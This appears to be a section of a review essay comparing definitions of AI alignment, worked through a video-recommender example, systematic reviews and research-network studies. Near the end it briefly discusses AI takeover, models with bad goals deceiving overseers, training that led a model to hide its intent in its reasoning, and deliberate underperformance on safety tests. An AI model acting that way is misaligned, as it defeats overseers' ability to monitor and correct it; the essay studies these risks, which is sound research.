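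Adding up utilities also conflicts with one of Russell's own moral judgements. If somebody's religion required killing you, Russell says, "your right to life trumps their deeply held religious belief every time". Limiting the weight of each believer's wish wouldn't guarantee this in a sum. If a life counts for one million and each wish for one, two million believers outweigh the life. To protect the life every time, the system would have to ignore such wishes or follow a rule that isn't a sum. Either way, it needs a moral standard for deciding which preferences count.

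### Are reward models good enough?

A more modest defence is that reward models are useful approximations. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) says utility functions let systems model trade-offs and find the best decision, but warns that conflicts between values make these functions hard to define.

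Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that a complete list of someone's comparisons would be far too long and wouldn't help with new choices. They also think a single reward function can suit narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or comfort against time. They object to using a single reward function for a general assistant that helps the same person with many parts of life over many years.

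How much error is tolerable depends partly on how hard a system pursues its objective. One theorem in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) suggests that if researchers misrepresent human values by any nontrivial amount, their checks will let some catastrophic objectives through. A second, milder theorem allows more error when people regard more states of the world as perfect. These results are a warning against relying on approximations in very powerful systems, but they don't favour role standards, because people could misstate those too. The model also assumes that numbers can represent human values, so it doesn't test whether they can.

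### Who chooses the standards?

Role standards don't remove the need to choose between values. *The Specification Trap* argues that even if values share no common scale, a system must settle on one policy. It can weigh the values implicitly, break ties arbitrarily, or leave each decision to people, which isn't practical on a large scale. A good assistant can leave a career decision to the user, but a hospital system that ranks emergency patients can't ask someone about each one. Whoever writes its standard has to decide how to weigh urgency against waiting time.

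Existing roles can also have bad standards. A secret policeman may have a clear professional code, but an AI system that met it perfectly would be appalling. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore don't think custom is enough. They argue that the people affected must be able to accept the standards, and that standards for systems with power over others should be legitimate as well as fair.

If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards that people would agree to hypothetically. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, groups that disagree could each run their own version. The researchers also expect people to agree on a few norms more easily than on a scale for ranking all consequences. That seems right for traffic rules. But a company that relies only on hypothetical agreement may imagine that everyone would accept what it already planned to do.

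Evidence from real people is therefore still necessary. Bridgers, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that an action can't be aligned with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions for judging. Bridgers adds that people's input should probably go beyond introspection and preference judgements. A preferentist might reply that people's views about standards are also preferences, so the new target is the same as the old one.

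The two approaches can still lead to different decisions. For example, a benefits office's AI system might follow a rule that saves 100,000 people a minute of paperwork each but wrongly cuts off one family's income for a year. Adding up preferences favours the rule if the small gains together outweigh the family's loss. Under the approach Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer, the office must be able to justify the rule to everyone it affects, and that family could reasonably reject it.

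## Two systematic reviews and the definitions they propose

Most of the definitions so far come from people setting out their own views of alignment. Two teams instead tried to find out how other researchers use the word, through systematic reviews. A systematic review searches the literature with fixed terms and selection rules, so that others can repeat the search. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, reviews work on value alignment. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Hua Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of research on people and AI. (Hua Shen is not the Shen who led the survey *Large Language Model Alignment*.) Both teams complained that researchers define alignment badly, and each proposed its own definition.

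| | McKinlay and colleagues | Hua Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Computer science papers in English, from the database Scopus | Leading venues in language technology, machine learning and human-computer interaction |
| Period | Up to November 2023 | Mainly January 2019 to January 2024 |
| Papers at the start | 734 | 34,213 |
| Papers in the review | 172, of which 85 in full | 411 |
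| People who coded each paper | One | Two |

### Definitions in 172 papers

McKinlay and colleagues kept 128 of the 734 papers and added 44 from their bibliographies. One person then "coded" the abstracts, introductions and conclusions, which means attaching labels to passages according to what they are about. The coder started without a list of labels, made them up as needed, and grouped them into themes. For the 85 papers coded in full, the team chose work on building or designing aligned systems, and left out papers on governance, the moral status of AI, or a single value such as fairness. There are six themes:

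- why researchers study value alignment, and from which disciplines
- the main challenges, such as expressing priorities and putting ethical theories into practice
- values themselves, including how they change and how to combine them
- how people and machines learn values and reason with them
- how people and AI agents work together
- how to design, build and test aligned systems

McKinlay and colleagues write that researchers broadly agree on a high-level understanding of alignment, but that their definitions vary, are "often shallow" and are sometimes missing. Some papers define value alignment as coordinating objective functions, probably under the influence of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Others state a broad goal but give little direction for reaching it, and a few concern the match between norms and values. In a 2025 preprint of the review, the team wrote that one norm-based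 definition "seems far removed from the others". The remark is not in the journal version, which covers the same 172 papers, so how far apart the definitions are is partly a matter of judgement.

They also found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and suggest a way to separate them. Values are the most general. Goals are what a person's values lead them to pursue in a particular situation, and preferences are priorities among the available options. For example, a woman who values her health might have the goal of running a marathon and prefer to run in the morning. If she injured her knee, an assistant that had learned only that she prefers morning runs would have no reason to suggest swimming instead.

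Researchers usually test their methods on simulations they have invented themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. McKinlay and colleagues think this is partly because of the confusion, since nobody can tell whether another team's test fits their own idea of value alignment. The tests can also be too easy. In one game, an agent learns to throw a rubbish bag towards the bin and not into another agent's path. Hardly anyone would defend the alternative, so the game can't show how well a method works when people disagree about values.

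### The definition, clause by clause

McKinlay and colleagues propose a definition with four parts. Suppose a care home has a robot that brings residents their medicine and reminds them to take it.

Value alignment is "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". In the first stage, people and agents identify the relevant values and turn them into something the agent can act on. In the second, called calibration, they check and correct the result, which may send them back to the first. The process has to continue because values, or what they require, change at different speeds. A robot may need to treat a resident differently from a nurse, and can move from one to the other in seconds. A resident's priorities may change over months. Societies change over centuries, so people who still understand honour no longer fight duels over it.

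The process aims to "express and implement abstract values in diverse contexts". The care home has to translate privacy into goals, rules or design features, because nobody can program it into the robot directly. One such rule might be not to mention medicine in front of visitors, but that would be wrong if the visitor were the resident's doctor.

The third clause is about "managing the cognitive limits of both humans and AI agents". People struggle to state their values except through concrete examples, and they make mistakes when they teach. An agent's picture of the world is artificial and may leave out things that people notice at once. The nurses might forget to tell the robot that one resident always sleeps late, and the robot might not realise that a resident who says nothing is upset.

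Finally, the process involves "balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands" that come from different groups' values. A resident may want to keep missed doses private, while his daughter wants to hear about every one and the manufacturer wants the data. McKinlay and colleagues note that different ways of combining these demands will probably benefit different people, and they want whoever chooses the method to be open about it.

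### Could one say that the robot is aligned?

Under this definition, developers cannot finish alignment before they release a system. If the manufacturer trained the robot on residents' preferences once and never checked it again, value alignment would have stopped, however good the first version was. The definition also excludes work that considers only the machine and postpones considering the people.

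The definition places far fewer limits on results. It requires only that the process aim to implement values, so the care home could consult everybody once a month, adjust the robot each time, and still have a robot that frightens the residents. This would still count as value alignment, though done badly.

"Value alignment" in this sense is an activity, like maintenance. An inspector who knows that a building's owner maintains the lift still needs a separate standard to judge whether the lift is safe. McKinlay and colleagues must have such a standard in mind for alignment, since they write about "value-aligned systems" and call alignment "inherently unstable", which in this sense can only describe a system's state. They come closest to giving a standard in an appendix, among the rules for selecting papers, where they describe aligned behaviour as behaviour "considered acceptable by humans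 according to their moral/social values". By that standard, one could say that the robot is aligned with the residents this week but not with their families.

McKinlay and colleagues don't expect any system to be aligned with everybody, and they think some misalignment is tolerable. An image generator that produces inoffensive pictures is misaligned with users who dislike them, but those users can probably find another generator. A system that pushes one group towards longer prison sentences is misaligned with that group, and the harm it does makes this unacceptable. McKinlay and colleagues say that deciding which misalignments to accept is another value judgement.

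The paper's conclusion defines value alignment differently, as enabling people and agents to interact in ways that "support multiple competing dynamic human values". The frightening robot met the other definition but would fail this one, because it doesn't support the residents' values. Ji and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining aligned behaviour separately from the alignment cycle.

### Aligning people to AI

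McKinlay and colleagues also call value alignment two-way, because people and AI agents adapt to each other. They mostly treat people's adaptation as a risk. They recommend "value checks" for people as well as machines, because someone who relies on AI agents for a long time might lose moral skills or drift from their own ideals.

Hua Shen and colleagues define "bidirectional human-AI alignment" as two connected processes, aligning AI to humans and helping people adapt to AI. Aligning AI to humans means using what people specify to train, steer and customise AI systems. The team chooses values, the last of Gabriel's six possible targets, as the target for this process, and wants them to be the plural values of everyone a system affects. It lists 69 values, based on Schwartz's theory, and found no papers in its collection that examined certain ones, including loyalty and protecting the environment.

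Aligning humans to AI means helping people adjust their thinking and behaviour to AI, so that they can understand it, criticise it and work with it. In the review, this covers lessons in how AI works, explanations of a system's output, learning when to trust a system, and audits. It also covers AI tutors, the effects of AI on jobs and education, and regulation.

The two main arguments for including all this are that some problems appear only when people use a system, and that using AI changes people. On the first point, an earlier study by Hua Shen and a co-author found that explanations which developers and researchers considered effective did not help people detect an AI system's errors. On the second, writers in another study who worked with an AI assistant came to see their writing differently and changed how they wrote, which created new requirements for future assistants. A system that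 matches its users could therefore stop matching them over time, even if nobody alters it.

### Does this change the subject?

One could object that teaching people about AI is useful but isn't alignment. Suppose a car's automatic brakes respond to other cars but not to bicycles. The manufacturer could improve the brakes or teach drivers to watch for cyclists. Either would prevent accidents, but teaching drivers wouldn't make the car better aligned with what they want.

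"Alignment" also means different things in the two halves of the definition. Hua Shen and colleagues want AI to match people's values, but they want people to understand AI and use it sensibly, not to match its values. Because the second half includes jobs and regulation, it is hard to think of any research on AI and society that would fall outside alignment.

A more serious worry is that people may adapt to a machine when the machine should have changed instead. If the care home's robot enters rooms without knocking, the residents may complain at first and then get used to it. Hua Shen and colleagues clearly wouldn't welcome this, since they want people to be able to criticise AI and to intervene when it pursues harmful strategies. But their definition refers only to supporting people's adaptation, and provides no way to tell useful adjustment from resignation.

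The best defence is that *x*, the thing being aligned, could be the person and the machine together. A driver who wrongly believes that the car will stop for a cyclist is as dangerous as a fault in the brakes, and correcting that belief makes the pair work better. People who understand a system can also give it better feedback, so the second process helps the first. These are good reasons to study both processes, but weaker reasons to call both "alignment", because someone told that alignment had improved wouldn't know whether the car had changed or only the driver.

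The term has since found some use, though largely at events with the same organisers. In *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Shen, Knearem and colleagues presented it to a special interest group at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. A workshop at a machine learning conference followed, and Shen, Knearem and colleagues then proposed another in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025). The review appeared at the 2025 NeurIPS conference as a position paper, a format for arguing a case. It says researchers still lack a clear, shared understanding of alignment and urges them to define it explicitly.

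### Sharing concepts before sharing values

In a third proposal, *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems must share the concepts they use to understand the world before they can share values.

Young children often think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching somebody pour the same amount into each. An adult and a child who want to divide some juice fairly may therefore disagree about how to do it. Machines can differ from people in less visible ways. One image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to label the snow behind them "wolf".

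Two speakers who use a word correctly may not share the concept behind it. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit at one moment in time", and everything the linguist sees would fit all three. Rane and colleagues raise the same doubt about a chatbot's English. They add that RLHF works on behaviour, so nobody knows whether it leads a model to form human-like concepts.

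They judge an AI system's understanding of a concept by what one could reasonably expect of another person. For "apple", psychologists could establish what people usually know, such as how apples look, feel and taste, and which kinds come to mind first. Developers could then test whether an AI system knows as much. Rane and colleagues expect progress from training on images, sound and touch as well as text, and from systems that clear up misunderstandings in conversation. They want talking to an AI system to work as well as talking to a person.

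The proposal identifies a gap in some of the formal definitions. Brown and colleagues' driver's test for robots works only if the human's and the robot's reward functions use the same features, which is a mathematical form of concept alignment. If a robot's only feature for juice is the height of the liquid, no set of weights will let its reward function represent volume.

It is less clear that shared concepts have to come first. The adult and the child both want equal amounts, so they may already share a value. They disagree about how to apply it, because they judge differently which amounts are equal. Christiano would call an assistant aligned but incompetent if it sincerely tried to divide the juice fairly but judged the amounts by height. People also cooperate without fully agreeing on what "love" or "democracy" means. Rane and colleagues recognise this, and answer that shared everyday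 language lets people discuss the difference. If so, a machine may need only enough common ground to have that discussion, and could work out the remaining concepts and the values at the same time.

### How much the reviews show about consensus

McKinlay and colleagues state that researchers share a high-level understanding, but their review's selection criteria guaranteed some of this agreement. To be included, a paper had to discuss how to get people and autonomous systems to act in aligned ways. It also had to define value alignment to some extent, in line with the team's working understanding that people and AI agents act "in ways that agree with each other". Papers with a very different idea of alignment would have been excluded.

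The same rule affects the finding about missing definitions. A paper without an explicit definition could qualify if it proposed a method that implied one, which is presumably how papers with "missing definitions" were included. The review excluded papers that neither defined the term nor implied a definition, so it can't show what share of the literature leaves alignment undefined. That share is probably higher than among these 172 papers. McKinlay and colleagues make the point about missing definitions in their introduction, with examples but no counts.

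The review's main search used the terms "value alignment", "alignment problem", "value-based reasoning" and "human preference", with variations. A paper about "AI alignment" that used none of these phrases could enter only through another paper's bibliography. An extra search for virtue ethics and the social contract supplied 31 papers, so the prominence of virtue ethics in the review partly reflects the decision to look for it. Scopus leaves out most workshops and many computer science conferences. The team also excluded writing on non-academic platforms, where Christiano published the definition of intent alignment.

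Hua Shen and colleagues had a larger collection and two coders for each paper, but their selection criteria also partly determined what they found. They included papers that could help answer any of six questions, such as how to improve people's understanding of alignment and how to design interfaces for working with AI. The collection therefore contains a good deal about people adjusting to AI, but the researchers who wrote those papers wouldn't necessarily call their subject alignment.

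Both collections end around the beginning of 2024, before most of the research on aligning large language models. McKinlay and colleagues acknowledge an "explosion of interest" since then. They say the newer work fits their analysis, but they base this on a few recent papers and recommend repeating the whole review.

Both proposed definitions differ from how researchers already use the word "alignment". Hua Shen and colleagues want to change that usage because, they say, earlier research often treats alignment as static and one-directional. McKinlay and colleagues make calibration one of the two stages of value alignment, though they report that the papers they analysed neglected it. Their definition also includes balancing different groups' demands, but most of those papers considered only two agents at a time.

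Both teams, working from different sources, found that researchers use several names for the alignment target interchangeably. Dönmez and Falenska's study, which covers papers up to 2025 and did not require them to include a definition, suggests that targets are still often unclear.

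## Where the definitions agree, differ and conflict

Whether a video app's recommender is aligned depends on the definition when the company wants people to watch for as long as possible and the recommender offers whatever will keep each viewer watching longest. Viewers click on what it offers, stay up until two, and regret it in the morning.

Real recommenders have had similar problems. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, write that early systems often maximised clicks, which rewarded catchy titles over good content. Companies then turned to measures such as time spent on a page. Stray and colleagues warn that replacing clicks with time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They want recommendations to match the goals of users, designers and society, which gives three candidates for the principal.

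### One recommender under every definition

The recommender does best under definitions based on what the operator wants. It follows the company's goals, so it is aligned under Hendrycks's narrow definition. Leike and colleagues require behaviour that accords with the intentions of the user, meaning whoever gives the agent its task. Here that is the company, so the recommender passes. If "user" meant the viewer, who may have intended to watch only one clip before bed, it would fail.

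On the *de dicto* reading of Christiano's definition, the recommender isn't aligned with anybody. It maximises watch time, which the company wants, but it isn't trying to do whatever the company wants. If the company decided that viewers should be asleep by midnight, the recommender would go on maximising watch time until engineers changed it. Christiano might say that it hardly makes sense to ask whether such a simple system is aligned.

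Russell and Norvig compare the objective that people put into a machine with their true preferences. Watch time is the wrong objective for viewers who would have preferred an early night. It may also be wrong for the company, which presumably wants profit, if regretful viewers cancel their subscriptions next year. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the machine is uncertain about what the human wants and learns from what they do. This recommender has a fixed objective, which doesn't change when viewers regret watching.

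Under the definition in Shen, Jin and colleagues' survey, the outer objective is at fault because watch time isn't a human value. The inner objective matches the outer one, since the recommender does pursue watch time. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, the recommender behaves in line with the company's intentions but arguably not with human values. It could be robust, interpretable and controllable and still fall short on ethicality.

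Even with a single viewer, a recommender can meet some of Gabriel's targets and miss others. Omar presses "play next", so the recommender follows his instructions. He keeps watching, so it also satisfies his revealed preferences. But he would have stopped if he had known how he would feel the next day, so it goes against his informed preferences, and losing sleep is against his interests. The same problem arises in surveys where the target is inferred from feedback, such as those by Jiang and colleagues and by Song. The recommender would do well if the feedback were clicks, but badly if developers asked Omar whether he regretted watching.

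Other definitions take several parties into account from the start. Gabriel and Keeling would say that the recommender favours its developer at the user's expense if the developer gains disproportionately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would want the people affected to agree on what a good recommender does, and few of those people would choose one that keeps tired viewers awake. Under Hua Shen and colleagues' definition, teaching viewers to set a time limit would be part of alignment, even though it wouldn't change the recommender.

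| Definition | What is aligned? | With what? | Who is the principal? | A matter of degree? | What is the evidence? | Is the recommender aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Motives | What H wants | H, left open | Left open | Signs of what the system is trying to do | Strictly, with nobody |
| Leike and colleagues | Behaviour | Intentions | Whoever sets the task | Yes | Behaviour on the task | Yes |
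| Russell and Norvig | The objective put in | True preferences | "The human" | Left open | People's behaviour | Not with viewers, and perhaps not with the company |
| Hendrycks, narrow version | The system's propensities | Goals or preferences | The operator | Left open | Tests of its propensities | Yes |
| LaCroix | A delegated task | The principals' true objectives | Everyone with a stake | Yes, on three axes | Audits and consultation | Not on the principals axis |
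| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | A human and a robot acting together | A shared reward function | The human | Yes | The reward they earn together | No, because it doesn't learn what viewers want |
| Brown and colleagues | A policy | A reward function | The human tester | Yes, with a cut-off at ε | A short test | With the company only |
| Sierra and colleagues | The rule "play what holds attention longest" | A value | Whoever supplies the preferences | Yes, from −1 to 1 | Possible or sampled paths | With revenue, but not with well-being |
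| Shen, Jin and colleagues | Outer and inner objectives | Human values | Humans in general | Left open | Mostly tests of outputs | The inner objective matches, but the outer one is wrong |
| Wang, Jiang, Song and their colleagues | Outputs | Expectations, intentions or preferences | Users or whoever gives feedback | Yes | Ratings and benchmarks | Yes by clicks, no by regrets |
| Ji and colleagues | Behaviour | Intentions and values | Humans, left open | Yes | Checks throughout the system's life | With intentions, but arguably not with values |
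| Gabriel | Conduct | Values | An individual or society | Minimal or maximal | Principles people endorse | Depends on whose values count |
| Gabriel and Keeling | A relation among four parties | Fair treatment of claims | User, developer and society | Has a threshold: no disproportionate gain | Principles from a fair process | No |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Conduct in a role | Standards for that role | Everyone affected | Left open | Whether those people could accept the standards | Probably not |
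| McKinlay and colleagues | A continuing process | Several groups' values | The people involved | Left open | Repeated checks | No, unless the company keeps consulting people |
| Hua Shen and colleagues | AI and people, each adapting | Values one way, understanding the other | Everyone affected | Left open | Studies of people using AI | No, though lessons for viewers would help |

### From owner to user to society

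Epsilon-value alignment makes it easy to see what happens when the principal changes. Suppose the recommender can fill Omar's evening in three ways. The company scores each by revenue, Omar scores it the next morning, and a panel of citizens scores its effect on public life:

| What plays | Company | Omar | Citizens' panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of angry political clips | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| A half-hour comedy | 5 | 8 | 5 |
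| A ten-minute local news report | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The recommender plays the political clips. Its gap from the best possible score is 0 for the company, 6 for Omar and 7 for the panel, so if ε is 2, it is aligned only with the company. If the company retrained it on Omar's scores, it would play the comedy, and the gaps would be 5, 0 and 3, so it would be aligned only with Omar. No choice comes within 2 of the best score for all three.

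Changing the principal can also reverse the answer under the definitions of Russell and Norvig, Leike and colleagues, and Sierra and colleagues. Christiano's strict reading gives the same answer for all three principals, since the recommender isn't trying to do what any of them wants. Hendrycks's narrow definition fixes the operator as principal, so viewers' regrets can't change the answer. Gabriel and Keeling's definition also gives a single answer, because it weighs all the parties' claims together.

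If the viewer is the principal, developers still need evidence of what is good for the viewer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems* that clicks and engagement no longer capture what matters to people. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of what they watched over a month and asking them, after some reflection, how happy they are with it. Their answers are probably better evidence than a late-night click, though people may feel guilty about an evening of viewing that did them good. Measuring the effects on people's lives is harder still. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) calls long-term well-being a major open problem, because developers would have to define it for each context, measure it in a working product, and optimise for results months or years away.

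### Three ideals that can conflict

Jha and colleagues argue that different meanings of "alignment" can lead to competing technical priorities. Their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning describes three ideals:

| Ideal | What is aligned? | With what? | The video recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure locally | Developers' intentions | Aligned |
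| Social Judiciousness | AI systems in the settings where people use them | An external normative standard | Misaligned if it worsens a trend such as addiction |
| Takeover Avoidance | What a very capable AI system optimises for | Targets that don't lead to a takeover | Little cause for concern, since it only picks videos |

Work on one ideal can set back another. For example, if engineers improve the recommender's predictions of what will keep Omar awake, it becomes more reliable at its task but worse for its viewers.

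Grietzer's earlier essay *The problem with the word alignment*, inspired by Jha's notes, describes a related dispute. Many mainstream researchers count progress on reliability as alignment work, while researchers worried about takeover dismiss it as capabilities research labeled as safety. Grietzer wants both sides to explain how they think progress on reliability affects the risk of takeover.

Jha and colleagues give the example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as facts. Reducing hallucination serves the first two ideals because it makes a chatbot more reliable and may limit the spread of misinformation. But a takeover would require a highly competent system, and a system with bad goals might deceive its overseers more effectively if it had a more accurate picture of its situation. Jha and colleagues therefore say that people focused on preventing takeover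 may not welcome fewer hallucinations unless developers also take specific countermeasures.

This is plausible, but the size of the effect probably depends on how developers reduce hallucinations. Giving a model better knowledge of the world could help it scheme. Training it to admit when it doesn't know something would be less useful for scheming, and would make the model easier to supervise if it learned to do so honestly. The paper doesn't measure the effect and leaves it to future research.

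Another of the paper's examples is more convincing. Developers can train a model so that its written reasoning doesn't look objectionable, but Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which such training caused a model to hide its intent. The training can therefore make the text people see more acceptable while making a dangerous plan harder to detect.

### Three objections

Jha and colleagues answer the objection that all these concerns belong to one underlying concept of alignment. They argue that if a measure promotes one ideal and undermines another, no single ideal can unify them. They compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which can't both be true of the same thing.

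By the same reasoning as this reply, health couldn't be a single concept, because running can strengthen the heart, damage the knees, and so improve one part of health while harming another. One concept of alignment could similarly include reliability, social effects and the avoidance of takeover, provided there was some way to weigh them. Gabriel and Keeling already expect the claims of different parties to conflict.

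Jha and colleagues also deny that the disagreement is purely about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so they infer that researchers who prefer other ideals must find a takeover implausible. That is probably true of many, but others may think a takeover is possible and still give priority to people AI is already harming.

A more modest objection is that the ideals mostly converge in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve more than one ideal. Filtering training data, for example, may help prevent both social harms and a takeover without making models much less reliable. Outside evaluations may also serve several ideals, but Jha and colleagues reply that an auditor might test whether a model can copy itself when the main worry is demographic bias. They note that the EU AI Act mentions alignment with human intent without distinguishing the ideals. The audit example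 shows that a vague word can lead to the wrong test, but an auditor with enough time could run both. The paper establishes that the ideals can conflict but does not show that such conflicts are common.

There is some evidence that research on AI ethics and AI safety is converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics with those of 1,780 on AI safety. They highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including poor benchmarks, malicious use and a lack of interpretability. The texts have also grown more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers.

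But ethics and safety researchers can study the same topic with different goals. Ethics researchers want explanations that people can act on, for example after a program rejects their loan application. Safety researchers more often study a model's internal mechanisms to monitor and control it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI writing tools may recently have made scientific prose more uniform, which would make the fields look more alike than they are.

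The remaining objection is that a claim about competing priorities needs data. Jha and colleagues reply that researchers must first work out which concepts to look for. This is a good defence of the claim that "alignment" has several meanings, which anyone can check by reading definitions, but a weaker defence of the claim that realistic work on one ideal sets back another, which is a prediction about what happens to AI systems. Jha and colleagues propose experiments that could test this prediction. One would measure whether reducing hallucinations improves the abilities a system needs for scheming. Another would test whether models with greater situational awareness are better at deliberately underperforming in safety tests.

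### What research networks show about meaning

Jha and colleagues cite Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* as evidence that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly cite their own side. However, Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship and deliberately did not use citations.

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

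The paper reports that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same community, significantly more than in comparison networks with shuffled labels or randomly rewired links. It also reports that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities, and concludes that contact between them depends on a few people.

Other figures in the study make the divide look less sharp. With shuffled labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and not from a split between safety and ethics. About 51% of the authors in the network were themselves mixed. An appendix to the preprint gives the share of pairs of authors who are at most five steps apart, where each step leads from one co-author to another:

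| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Safety and safety | 23.6% |
| Safety and ethics | 16.9% |
| Ethics and ethics | 15.0% |

Ethics researchers are slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. The figure for safety and ethics is still below the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect if the labels were assigned at random.

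Co-authorship is good evidence of who works with whom, but weak evidence of what they mean by "alignment". Frequent co-authors may define the word differently or, like some of the researchers that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed, not define it at all, while a safety researcher and an ethicist who have never met may both accept Gabriel's definition. The keywords are also a problem because the safety list includes "value misalignment" and "AI alignment research". An ethics paper that uses either phrase counts as mixed, which presupposes that "alignment" is a safety term.

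Citations could show which definitions researchers know about and how a definition spreads from one field to another. But people also cite work to criticise it, or because everyone else does. *What holds AI safety together*, another study of co-authorship, avoided citations partly because it is hard to tell whether they express approval. To compare meanings, researchers have to read each paper to see what it proposes to align and with what, as Dönmez and Falenska did for alignment targets.

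The two papers give conferences opposite advice. Jha and colleagues want separate submission tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment research, since each kind requires its own expertise. Roytburg and Miller want joint tracks and mixed review panels. If a paper were about increasing watch time, specialist reviewers would probably be better at finding its technical errors, but a mixed panel would be more likely to ask whether viewers regretted the extra hours.
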